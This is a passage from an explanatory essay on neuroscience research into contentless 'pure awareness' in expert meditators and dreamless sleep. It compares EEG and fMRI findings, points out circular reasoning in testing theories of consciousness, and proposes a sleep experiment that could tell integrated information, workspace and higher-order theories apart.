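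Alpha activity was far weaker and theta activity stronger in the last five minutes than at rest. In the fMRI recordings, connections strengthened within a network involved in directing attention and weakened between that network and the auditory cortex. Connections also weakened at the back of the default mode network, a set of areas active when people think about themselves or let their minds wander. Winter and colleagues interpret this as sustained attention shutting out both sounds and thoughts.

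Most of the fall in alpha happened by the middle of the meditation, when the meditator's experience still had contents. The rise in theta, especially towards the front of the head, distinguished the final phase more clearly. But that phase always came last, after 25 minutes of lying still, so some of the change could be due to time. The team also identified the phase from the meditator's own report, and he co-wrote the paper.

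These results are hard to combine with Boly's. Winter's team analysed only theta and alpha, not gamma, and a rise in theta is hard to reconcile with a fall in power at all frequencies. Boly's meditators also typically describe vast space, whereas Winter's reported no space at all. Tononi and Boly accept that people can have experiences that do not feel extended. But if bare awareness arises from inactive grids, as they suggest, it should feel spatial.

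A 2025 preprint, *Distilling the neurophenomenological signatures of pure awareness during Transcendental Meditation*, compared 33 experienced practitioners with matched people who counted silently. Practitioners reported more intense pure awareness than the counters, regardless of how many years they had practised. The researchers then trained programs to tell the two groups' EEG recordings apart. The most useful features were the signal's unpredictability over time and the shape of its non-rhythmic background activity, while synchrony between brain areas was the least useful. When the researchers compared the practitioners' meditation with their own rest, synchrony between areas in slow rhythms was the most useful feature and unpredictability was hardly useful at all.

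The apparent signature of pure awareness depends on what researchers compare it with. Counting is an odd baseline because it also changes brain activity, and the counters' recordings still showed its effects during the rest that followed.

Hinterberger, Schmidt and colleagues (2014), in *Decreased electrophysiological activity represents the conscious state of emptiness in meditation*, recorded 50 people with varying amounts of meditation practice. Slow and fast activity both fell during "thoughtless emptiness", which agrees with Boly. But an abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* reports increased delta and gamma activity during deep absorption in 12 experts, one from a yogic tradition and 11 from a Buddhist one. Absorption often includes bliss, so these experts may have been in a different state.

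Weaker alpha is the most common finding in the studies of experts, but it can't be a sign of awareness without content, because Chowdhury and colleagues also found it before cessations, periods in which their meditator reported having no awareness at all.

### From awake meditators to sleepers

If further recordings confirm that expert meditators can be conscious with no thoughts, objects or sense of self, that would be a serious problem for any theory on which consciousness requires such contents. It would not show that the same thing happens in sleep, because the meditators are awake and, by their own account, more alert than usual. A sleeping brain may lose its readiness to respond along with the contents of consciousness.

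Integrated information theory gives a reason to doubt that pure presence is a good model of N3. Boly's meditators had less slow activity during pure presence than in the comparison conditions, whereas people in N3 have much more. If the theory is right, pure presence is a better guide to stretches of sleep in which the back of the brain has few slow waves. Winter and colleagues propose a closer link with sleep, suggesting that content-free awareness is a form of disconnected consciousness. They note that alpha also falls in REM sleep and under ketamine, when people lose touch with their surroundings. But people in those conditions usually have vivid contents.

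Ferrarelli and colleagues found extra gamma activity in sleeping meditators roughly where Boly's team found less during pure presence, so this finding doesn't support a simple extension either. The two results are compatible if the sleeping meditators were not in a contentless state.

### Theories tested on agreed cases

Researchers usually test a theory of consciousness on cases whose status they already agree about. People who are awake or dreaming count as conscious, and people in dreamless sleep do not. Tononi and Boly list the disappearance of consciousness in dreamless sleep among the facts their theory explains, and cite low perturbational complexity in that state as support. If we then use the theory to judge a sleeper who reports bare presence, the reasoning goes in a circle:

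1. Researchers assume that dreamless sleepers are unconscious.
2. They find that the cortex in dreamless sleep responds to a pulse in a simple, uniform way.
3. They conclude that consciousness requires a complex response.
4. A dreamless sleeper says that they felt present, but the response of their cortex was simple, so the researchers conclude that the sleeper is mistaken.

The fourth step only repeats the assumption in the first.

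A theory can avoid this circular reasoning if evidence from outside sleep supports it. For example, integrated information theory predicts that changing the connections between neurons changes experience even if their activity stays the same. In an experiment that Tononi and Boly describe, volunteers repeatedly saw two nearby spots flash together, which should briefly strengthen the connections between the areas of cortex that respond to them. Afterwards, the space between two other, more distant spots looked smaller. The volunteers were awake and could say what they saw, so the test didn't depend on any assumption about sleep. However, the researchers assumed, and did not show, that the activity caused by the distant spots was unchanged.

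Even with many successes of this kind, theories would still face the same problem as brain markers tested under deep anaesthesia. Consciousness and its ordinary contents are present or absent together in nearly all the cases researchers agree on, so a theory of what the brain needs for images and thoughts would pass the same tests as a theory of what it needs for any experience. The two theories would make different predictions only about contentless states, and researchers disagree about whether those states are conscious.

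### A sleeper the theories disagree about

The theories would disagree most clearly about a sleeper whose cortex is quiet but responsive at the back while strong slow waves disrupt the front. Integrated information theory predicts that this sleeper should be conscious, because it does not treat the front as necessary. Workspace theorists would expect no experience, since a disrupted frontal cortex could not take part in a broadcast and there would be nothing to broadcast anyway. Higher-order theorists who locate the higher-order state in the prefrontal cortex would also expect no experience.

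To find such sleepers, researchers could adapt Siclari's method of waking people when their brain activity crosses a threshold. They would wake people when slow and fast activity were both weak at the back of the head and slow activity was strong at the front. Before some awakenings, they would give magnetic pulses over the back of the brain to check that it could still respond in a complex way. They would also wake the same people when slow waves were strong everywhere. After each awakening, they would ask whether anything had been on the person's mind, whether the person had felt present and, if so, what that was like.

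| Theory | Back quiet but responsive, slow waves at the front | Slow waves at the back and the front |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Presence, probably with a sense of open space | No experience |
| Global workspace | No experience | No experience |
| Higher-order, with a prefrontal second state | No experience | No experience |
| Metzinger's alertness model | Presence if the brain is still modelling its alertness | Presence on the same condition |

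The predictions concern what sleepers experience, but researchers would have only their reports on waking. Workspace theorists could accept that waking itself produces some reports of presence. They should then expect such reports equally often in both conditions, provided that people wake equally easily from each. If the reports were much more common when the back of the brain was responsive, and people mentioned open space without being prompted, that would favour integrated information theory. If the reports were equally common, the theory's proponents could still say that sleepers had forgotten their experience, unless they had predicted beforehand how often such reports would occur.

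Siclari's volunteers could dream with slow waves at the front of the brain, which is a problem for theories that rely on frontal areas. Defenders of these theories can reply that the slow waves only partly disrupted those areas, so the experiment would also need to test this with pulses over the front. Sleepers may rarely be in the required condition, because the back of the brain tends to be either slowed or busy with a dream. Integrated information theory would then still allow contentless sleep, but most people would have very little of it.
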